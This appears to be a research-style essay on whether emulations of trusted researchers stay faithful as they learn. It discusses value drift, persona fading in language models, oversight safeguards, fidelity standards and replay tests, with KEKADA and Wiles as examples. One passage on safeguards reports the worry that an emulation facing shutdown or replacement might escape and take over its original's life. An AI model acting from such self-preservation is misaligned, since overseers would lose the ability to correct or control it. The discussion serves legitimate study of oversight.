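After ten years, she accepts about one missed action in ten. The starting person would have been appalled, though no version of her along the way objected to a change. Even if each version approves of the next, the first may not approve of the last.

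In the reverse of this example, the researcher starts by accepting 1,024 missed actions and halves her limit every year, until after ten years she accepts one. Most people would say she had learned to be careful. But the stepwise test passes both versions, and the starting person's veto would stop both in the second year. Neither test can distinguish growing careless from growing careful, because that requires an opinion about what the limit should be.

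The starting person might change her mind if she heard all ten years of reasons, and in some cases she should. A mathematician who thought in 1986 that the modularity conjecture was out of reach would have been wrong to keep that opinion after checking Wiles's proof. But to weigh ten years of reasons properly, the starting person would have to do much of the learning herself, and by then she would no longer be the starting person.

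Asking the person after she has changed whether she endorses the change is easier, but her answer is almost worthless. Carlsmith points out that someone who has come to value Y will usually endorse whatever process led her there, since it led her to what she now thinks is right. Someone brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips could describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

More checking at each step doesn't remove the problem either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, and taking only steps that another ten copies would endorse after thinking about them for a thousand years. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. He is asking what could define a person's true values, and he says that finding a process better than her present judgement is a different and easier task. Builders only need to do the easier one. But ten copies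 of the researcher from year 4 would share her limit and her willingness to double it, so they would all approve the step to year 5.

### Different books in a different order

Carlsmith also worries that a person could end up with quite different values if she read the same books or had the same experiences in a different order. In the experiment with magic eggs, the order of six examples similarly affected which rule people found.

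Carlsmith's best example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She thinks of the book as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live. Carlsmith asks which view is right and finds no fact that settles it. An emulation of her that read the novel in its first year might end up with different aims from one that never came across it, and each would think the other had gone wrong.

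One could reply that some of these routes are just growth. People get many of their values from the friends they happen to make and the books they happen to read, and we don't usually call that a malfunction. Carlsmith considers one way to separate growth from corruption, which is to ask whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. By this test, a speaker who could convince her of anything is suspect, and the novel is not, because it persuades people by what it says. But the test also counts against people's attachment to their home town, since they would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there.

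People who rely on an emulation may not need it to reach the same views whatever it learns. Two students of one good teacher can turn out very differently and both be trustworthy. Carlsmith thinks his possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot but still all reject some things, such as torturing cats. Builders could therefore give several emulations of the same person different reading lists and rely mainly on the rejections they share. That agreement would partly reflect the values they all started with, which are the reason for choosing that person, but it would also reflect any flaw they all started with.

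Carlsmith concludes that such selves are advisers, and that it's up to the person to decide how far to defer to them. He is inclined to trust a version of himself who has seen more but is no cleverer than he is. He becomes less confident as the versions he imagines become more alien. One has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with patterns of light whose appeal it can't explain to him. He considers a world full of happy puppies a safer bet. Similarly, people could accept a changed emulation's proofs, which they can check, and treat its changed opinions about what matters as advice.

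### Characters that fade

Language models that play a character for a long time can drift out of the role, which could easily be mistaken for a person changing. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge, style and personality, and their answers became more like those of the same models with no role. The effect was stronger when users gave them tasks than when users interviewed them about themselves. The conversations stayed well within the models' length limits, so the instructions describing the character were still in the input.

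This kind of drift can even make a model safer. At first, the models playing characters were more willing than the plain models to help with harmful requests, but they became less willing as the characters faded.

The result suggests that an emulation of the researcher that exists only as a description in a prompt may, after a long enough run on a practical task, turn back into the developer's default assistant, which nobody chose for its judgement about alignment research. It doesn't show how people change, because the models' weights were fixed and the characters had no real lives to compare the drift with. The models also went back to what they would have been without the role, whereas Wiles in 1994 was using methods he hadn't known in 1986.

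*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction in models' activations that measures how far they are from their default assistant character. The study tracked this measure through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where it was before. In the update rule, this means the next state depended a lot on e(t) and rather little on s(t). In someone who learns, s(t) matters a great deal, which is why Wiles could use Kunz's paper in 1991 but not when he first read it.

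Builders could use this to tell the two kinds of change apart. If the emulation's opinions move toward those of the same model without a role, the character is probably fading. If it reaches opinions that neither the starting person nor the plain model would have reached, learning is a more likely explanation, though not the only one. Training the weights on the person's record also seems to help keep the character stable. In simulations of civic debates, *Point of Order* (2025) measured how well each simulated speech could be matched to the right speaker. Between early and late turns, this score changed by an average of 0.080 for models with such training and 0.128 for models that only had a prompt.

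### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is a limit on how long the emulation runs. Many people have spent a few years working on one problem with human colleagues, so the ordinary reasons for trusting someone still apply to an emulated person who does the same in simulated time. But the limit also prevents her from learning whatever she would have learned next. A five-year limit would have stopped Wiles in the late summer of 1991, just as he was taking up Flach's construction. An eight-year limit would have ended within weeks of his proof, and no one could have known in 1986 that he would need eight years.

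When learning shrinks the differences between an emulation and the person, an emulation that starts out quite unlike her gets closer to her as it learns, so stopping early would leave it less faithful. Short runs help most when learning magnifies those differences.

As another safeguard, the builders can keep the changed emulation's results, shut it down, and have a fresh copy of the starting person judge them. Little is lost if the result is a proof. If it's a judgement about which research programme deserves the next five years, the fresh copy has only notes to go on, and she will tend to revise the conclusion toward what she already believed.

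The builders could save a copy at the end of every simulated year and, when the run is over, ask each copy what she thinks of the final one. In the oversight example, the copies from years 9 and 10 would be content and every earlier copy would object, which would show that the final limit was unacceptable to most of her earlier versions. The builders could also ask the starting person about each year in turn, and find that her objections begin in year 2. They would still have to decide whether she was right to object, but they would know which year's reasons to read first.

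The third safeguard is the living original, who can review the emulation's work while it runs. At a hundred times human speed, a simulated year takes 3.65 days. If the emulation pauses for one day after each simulated year for her review, its overall speed falls to about 78 times human speed. If she needs a month to understand a year of unfamiliar work, it falls to about 11 times. Reviewing only a sample would be faster, but she could easily miss slow changes in the emulation's aims.

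She is also no longer the starting person. She can't judge the work well without following it closely, and if she does follow it, she goes through much of the same learning and may be persuaded by the same bad arguments. If the emulation keeps adjusting to stay close to her, as Wyeth's worry about drift might suggest, it will be adjusting toward someone who hasn't learned what it has.

Some of these measures could also damage the trust they are meant to protect. Wyeth suggests that an emulation whose original forced it to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over the original's life. A copy that knows it will be shut down after a week, or replaced by an earlier version of itself when its opinions change, could have a similar motive that the trusted researcher never had. Before copying her, the builders could ask which limits she would accept as an emulation. But no one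 has ever been an emulation, so she can't assess that experience in advance either.

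## Standards of fidelity for an emulation that learns

Someone who calls an emulation faithful to a person could be holding it to any of these standards:

- Same answers: it gives the answers she would give.
- Same start: it matches the starting person.
- Same steps: it matches how she changes, step by step.
- Possible endpoint: it ends somewhere she could have ended.
- Correct answer: it reaches a correct answer by any route.

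The first two standards are much the same for a snapshot that only has to say what she already thinks, but they differ once she has to learn. Three imaginary cases show where, all using copies of Andrew Wiles made in the late summer of 1986. The first copy can't form lasting memories. It can follow an argument all day, but it wakes up every morning as Wiles was that summer. The second learns faster than he did, and needs two worked examples where he needed four. The third case is a pair of perfect copies, which also learn exactly as Wiles did, in separate rooms. One room has a library strong in commutative algebra, and the other has as many books on Iwasawa theory.

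### The answers she would give

The same-answers standard depends on a conditional about what she would say if someone asked her. Philosophers often use conditionals in definitions. For example, a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions, and an option is good if a fully rational and informed person would desire it. In *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, Shope (1978) argued that many of his contemporaries made the same mistake with such definitions, including John Rawls in his definition of "good".

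The conditional fallacy is to forget that making the "if" part of a conditional true may change the thing in question. Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* illustrates it with a shy chameleon that blushes red whenever people look at it. If red things are defined as those that would look red if normal observers looked at them, the chameleon counts as red even while it sits unobserved on a leaf and is green.

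Asking Wiles for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986 would have changed him, as looking at the chameleon changes its color. If someone had asked him that summer and waited, he would have given them a correct proof in 1994. By the conditional, that proof was already his answer in 1986, even though he had no idea then how to prove the theorem.

The philosopher C. B. Martin raised the same problem for dispositions, which are tendencies such as fragility or a quick temper. The simple account is that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) describes Martin's counterexample, in which a machine cuts the power to a live wire the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if anyone tested it. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited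 and revised*, rejecting the simple account is now the standard view.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it "would straight away vanish if put to the test". A thing can also finkishly lack a disposition, if testing for it would produce it, as when a machine makes a dead wire live as soon as someone touches it. Lewis points out that neither case requires anything strange. An ordinary circuit breaker is enough, if the response takes a while and the breaker can interrupt it.

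In 1986, Wiles was disposed to say that the techniques of Iwasawa theory would be enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The only serious way to test that opinion was to have him try them, and trying them eventually changed his mind. He also lacked the ability to prove the theorem, and working on it gave him that ability. Lewis accepts that one thing can have opposite dispositions at the same time, provided one of them is finkish, meaning that it would disappear when tested. So the answer about Iwasawa theory that Wiles would have given at once and the one he would have given after years of work were both his.

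"What would she say?" can therefore mean what she would say now or what she would say after learning. Lewis's repair of the simple account of dispositions makes the first question fairly clear. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if some inner property it has now, kept for long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. For a person, that means asking what she would say if she kept her present knowledge and convictions until she had finished answering, which we can find out from a snapshot of her.

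Lewis also warns against keeping too much the same. If nothing changed inside a glass when someone struck it, the glass couldn't bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break. Similarly, a person whose state couldn't change at all couldn't follow a question to its end. The builders of a snapshot have to let the person think without letting her learn, and there's no natural line between the two. Wiles was doing both when he solved his last remaining case while reading Mazur's paper in May 1993. For the copy without lasting memory, the line is a night's sleep, which is arbitrary.

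### Asking for advice instead

Another repair, which Suikkanen credits to Michael Smith, separates the person who judges from the person being judged. Suppose a squash player who has just lost can't shake hands with his opponent without losing his temper and hitting her. A fully rational version of him would shake hands calmly, so under the definition of a good option, the actual player should too. Smith instead asks what the rational version would want the actual player to do, which is to keep away from his opponent.

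After five simulated years, a learner emulation might prefer a project that only someone with its background could carry out. So the builders should ask it directly what they should do with the background they have.

The emulation's surroundings can still distort its advice. Suikkanen makes a similar point about Nicholas Southwood's theory that an act is wrong if perfectly rational people, deliberating together, would agree to forbid it. Such people would never settle a disagreement by force, and they would all know this, so they would have no use for a rule against it. The theory therefore implies that coercion isn't wrong. Similarly, an emulated researcher who spent years among copies of herself, none of whom ever lied to her, would have had little reason to learn how to catch a liar. Her advice on overseeing a deceptive AI system could then be weak, however faithful the emulation was.

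### After learning what, and where

The second question, what she would say after learning, has no answer until someone specifies an environment. The starting person and the update rule determine how experiences would change her, but not which experiences she has.

What a faithful emulation of Wiles would say depends partly on how much time he has. By the end of August 1994, after eight years on the problem, Wiles had no proof and his latest attempt had stalled. Less than three weeks later he had one. The emulation's answer also depends on whose results he can use, because Flach's construction drew Wiles into the attempt during which he noticed the special primes he needed. The two copies with different libraries could easily reach different conclusions about how to attack the theorem. Both would be faithful, because each would say what Wiles would have said after years with that library.

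The question of what she would say after five years comes closer to having an answer if it specifies her resources. For example, she might have access to any paper published before 2027, two colleagues who reply within a day, and the means to run 200 experiments of a certain size. This still leaves out luck and the order in which things reach her, but she can at least search a library instead of being limited to a fixed reading list.

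Whoever chooses the emulation's environment also has power over the result. Even if the emulation is a perfect copy of a trusted person, whoever stocks her library can influence her conclusion by leaving out one side of a dispute or including many failed attempts at an approach they dislike. A library that supplies whatever she asks for is harder to rig. The fairest environment might be the one she would really have had, but for an emulation running at a hundred times human speed it doesn't exist yet, because her colleagues haven't written next year's papers.

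### A complete description of the starting person

One reply is that all this is unnecessary, because a complete description of the starting person already includes how she would learn. Wiles in 1986 had a brain that would change in certain ways when he read certain things. Anyone who copied all of it would also have copied how he would learn.

Lewis considers a similar objection about glass. Someone could say that a finkishly fragile glass really has a compound disposition: a tendency to break when struck and a tendency to lose that fragility when struck. On this view, the simple account only seems to fail because we are considering just one of the two tendencies.

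For emulations, the reply is partly right. If the starting person includes her update rule, an emulation with the same start also takes the same steps. On this view, the copy without lasting memory doesn't match Wiles even on the first morning, because Wiles could form lasting memories. Builders of a brain emulation would have to treat the update rule as part of the person, but a person's writings give a language model little to learn that rule from.

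But a complete description of the person still doesn't tell us where she would end up. Lewis answers the objection about glass with a sorcerer who has taken a liking to one glass off a production line. He only watches it, ready to cast a spell that will save it if anyone strikes it. A complete description of this glass would be the same as for any other on the line, but if struck, the others would break and this one wouldn't, because of something outside the glass. A complete description of Wiles in 1986 would include how he would react to a construction like Flach's, but not that Flach would come up with one.

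Lewis's other example, which suits researchers even better, is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis says that the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. A mathematician who never publishes an error may similarly owe this to a careful colleague. Nicholas Katz's questions led Wiles to the gap in his proof. An emulation of Wiles alone would lack some of the reliability that people associate with his name.

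### How the three cases fare

Here are the results for each case. The same-answers standard has two rows because it asks two questions.

| Standard | Copy without lasting memory | Copy that learns faster | Two copies, different libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers, now | passes | passes | both pass |
| Same answers, after learning | fails | fails if it gets the same material as the original | both pass, each for its own library |
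| Same start | passes, unless the start includes how she learns | passes, unless the start includes how she learns | both pass |
| Same steps | fails | fails | both pass |
| Possible endpoint | fails, unless she might have learned nothing | usually passes | both pass, if she could have had either library |
| Correct answer | passes only if the problem needs little learning | may pass sooner than the original | one may pass and the other fail |

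A copy that learns faster than Wiles fails the same-steps standard, though the difference may not matter much. If Wiles needed four examples and the copy needs two, they agree after the first and fourth examples but not after the second and third. A looser standard could compare only the order of the states they pass through, and the copy would meet it if speed were the only difference.

A copy that runs faster than the original will usually differ in other ways too, because the rest of the world doesn't speed up with it. A copy that had reached Wiles's position of August 1991 two years early would not have had Flach's construction. It might have avoided a detour of about three years, or it might have missed the special primes that Wiles noticed on the way. A copy that differed only in speed, and changed by the same amount after each experience, would pass every row of the table if its library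 and colleagues could keep up.

The possible-endpoint standard is more forgiving than it sounds. In an earlier example, a researcher tried a new method that worked 70% of the time and had about a 3% chance of giving it up after three early failures. Suppose an emulation of her gave it up in 60% of runs. Every run would still pass, because each ended somewhere she could have ended. To see the problem, the builders would have to run the emulation many times and compare how often it reached each endpoint with how often she would have. They can rerun the emulation as often as they like, but they can observe only one outcome for her.

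"Could have" is also vague. A trusted researcher could have joined a cult, so if the standard allowed every environment she might conceivably have met, an emulation that joined one would pass. The builders would have to limit the standard to environments she was reasonably likely to meet, and say what they counted as likely.

The correct-answer standard doesn't really measure fidelity, since a program that found a proof of Fermat's theorem by a method no person could follow would pass it without resembling anybody. So would a language model that played Wiles in 1986 and repeated the proof from its training data. This hardly matters for a proof, because other people can check it. But nobody can check the answer to a question like which oversight method to rely on for the next five years, which is why the builders wanted a particular person's judgement.

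For open questions like that one, the same-steps standard comes closest to what builders want, because the two copies that learn differently from Wiles fail it and both copies that only read different books pass. Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a good endpoint, since a perfect copy of the researcher who doubled her tolerance for missed harmful actions every year would match her at every step. The standard is also useful only if somebody can measure how well an emulation meets it.

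### Replaying a researcher's record

The obvious way to measure whether an emulation learns as the person did is to replay her past. The builders choose a date and make an emulation using only what she had written and done by then. They give it the next thing she read or the next result she got, and ask what it would do now. It might name an experiment, a paper to read or a view it has abandoned. They compare its answer with what she did. Then, whether or not the two match, they tell it what she did and what happened, and move on to the next step.

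A better test than an exact match is how much probability the emulation gave to the step she took, since she could sensibly have done several things. If it gave her next experiment a 30% chance, and a model of a typical researcher in her field gave it 5%, the emulation has captured something particular to her. The comparison is necessary because a model can score well on general ability alone, as the benchmark of 217 researchers showed. The emulation also must not have any information about how her work turned out.

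No one can say what score a perfect emulation would get. Park and colleagues could use their respondents' consistency with themselves as a ceiling, but a researcher can't make the same discovery twice. If the builders showed her the same results again, she would already know what they meant, so a second test couldn't measure how she reasons without that knowledge.

### KEKADA and Hans Krebs

The closest precedent is KEKADA, a program from the 1980s. In 1932, the biochemist Hans Krebs, working with Kurt Henseleit, discovered the urea cycle, through which the liver makes urea to rid the body of surplus nitrogen. Ornithine, an amino acid, combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to make citrulline, which takes up more ammonia and becomes arginine. Arginine then reacts with water to give urea and ornithine, and the ornithine can start the cycle again.

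Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon wrote KEKADA to model how Krebs made his discovery. Their 1988 paper, *The processes of scientific discovery*, describes a research programme of building programs that make discoveries and simulate the paths distinguished scientists took to theirs. They could simulate Krebs's path because the historian Frederic Holmes had reconstructed Krebs's work in detail.

Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, explain how the program works. It starts with a surprising result and some background facts, and then repeats a cycle:

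1. It generates hypotheses that might explain the surprise and picks one by a fixed scheme of preferences.
2. It proposes experiments to test the hypothesis and sets an expected range for each result, such as urea forming at a rate between 2 and 10.
3. A person types in the result.
4. If the result is within the range, the program adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis and continues. If the result is outside the range, say a rate of 20, it drops what it was doing and starts again with the new surprise.

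KEKADA had 43 rules of thumb, such as trying to make a surprising effect bigger and checking whether related substances behave the same way. Kulkarni and Simon counted 28 of the rules as independent of any field and the other 15 as specific to a domain such as biochemistry.

Their worked example is a discovery Krebs made a year later. They gave KEKADA the unexpected finding that ornithine produces ammonia in slices of kidney. The program tried to magnify the effect and failed, then tested other amino acids and found that they also produced ammonia. Glutamic acid yielded less of one product than the program had predicted. It added arsenite, a poison that blocks some reactions, and the amount of ammonia unexpectedly rose. After several negative results it hypothesized that glutamic acid was combining with ammonia, tested this, and found glutamine, which nobody had known to play a part in metabolism.

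In the terms of this report, KEKADA is a learner emulation of a very small part of Krebs. Its state is its list of hypotheses and its confidence in each, its experiences are the results the user types in, and its update rule is its set of 43 rules. It might pass a same-steps test on this one problem, though it knows almost nothing else Krebs knew. Kulkarni and Simon say its behaviour matched that of scientists very well and that it is a good model of the methods Krebs used. But they based it on historical records, which are coarser than transcripts of people thinking aloud, so a "step" here is an experiment rather than a thought.

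### What KEKADA's builders already knew

KEKADA benefited a good deal from hindsight. Kulkarni and Simon extracted its strategies from records of how scientists had worked, so its close match with Krebs partly reflects what they built in. They also gave the program the surprising finding it started from and, in the glutamine run, three existing theories about the reaction it was studying. One of its rules, which applies only to the biochemistry of the early 1900s, looks for chains in which substance A turns into B and B into C. The urea cycle consists of such steps, so the program could only consider explanations of the right general shape, which made its job much easier than Krebs's.

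The user also has to supply the result of every experiment the program proposes, including any that Krebs never ran, and so has to know modern biochemistry or look it up.

Kulkarni and Simon report, however, that the same system also rediscovered the structure of common alcohol, which Williamson had worked out in 1853, and the fact that switching on a current in one coil produces a current in another. It used 31 of its 43 rules on more than one task, so the rules weren't simply a script for the urea cycle. Kulkarni and Simon concede that scientists use many other methods, and that the program in its present form "would not be a good experimental scientist". The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science says that the first computer models of discovery, from the 1960s, were too simple to capture the gist of discovery. It also says that Holmes, Simon and Gerd Graßhoff each studied the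 urea cycle independently. A modern replay test could therefore use more than one reconstruction of what Krebs did. It would need to, because a historian's account of why he ran an experiment is an interpretation.

KEKADA never changes its own rules either. It can lower its confidence in a hypothesis, but it can't learn from a month of failed experiments that it has been choosing them badly.

### What a replay hides

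In a replay, the builders correct the emulation after every step. If it would have given up on a method in March but the person didn't, they record one error, tell it that the person carried on, and ask what it would do in April. Without that correction, the emulation would spend April on something else.

Suppose an emulation agrees with her on 95% of decisions in a replay. If each decision carries the same risk, the chance that it makes 40 decisions on its own without departing from her path is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. At 99% agreement, the chance is 67%. Some departures won't matter, since she might have read two papers in the other order and learned the same from them. The replay score doesn't show which departures matter, because the replay stops each one before it has any consequences. Whether errors shrink or grow when the emulation runs on its own depends on the gap model discussed earlier.

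Two emulations can also have the same replay score and behave very differently alone. Imagine that both have to track how promising she finds a method, on a scale from 0 to 100. At each step, one of them is off by a point in either direction at random, and the other is always a point too high. To keep the example simple, suppose that learning neither shrinks nor magnifies the errors. The table shows how far from her each would typically be if the builders let it run alone for a while before correcting it:

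| Steps alone before correction | Errors in both directions | Errors always upward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary replay) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 50 | 7 | 50 |

Two emulations of a person can make errors of the same size, with one's errors varying in direction and the other's tending in one direction. In an ordinary replay, they look the same if the builders record only the size of each error. After 50 steps alone, the first is still a fair guide to the person's opinion and the second is useless. Builders should therefore check whether an emulation's errors tend in one direction, and let it run alone for longer and longer stretches to see how fast it drifts.

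A replay also gives the emulation hints. If the builders hand an emulation of Wiles the papers he was using in the spring of 1991, they are telling it that commutative algebra is worth studying, which took him years to find out. His account mostly mentions the reading that turned out to matter, so almost every item in a replay based on it would be a clue. A diary or a library's borrowing records would be better, because they would include the books that didn't help.

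Letting the emulation run alone removes the hints but requires an environment that can respond to choices she never made. This is easiest in mathematics and computing, where the emulation can write a proof or run a program and see whether it works. In biochemistry, someone would have to run the experiments or, as with KEKADA, type in the results.

The builders could avoid hindsight by testing an emulation alongside a researcher who is still working. Each month, before she decides what to do next, it would record its prediction of what she will do and conclude. Nobody could leak the outcome to it, because there wouldn't be one yet. They could also run a second copy that they never correct and compare it with her once a year. After two years they would have some measure of how well each copy had kept up with her, though two years is short compared with the eight that Wiles needed.
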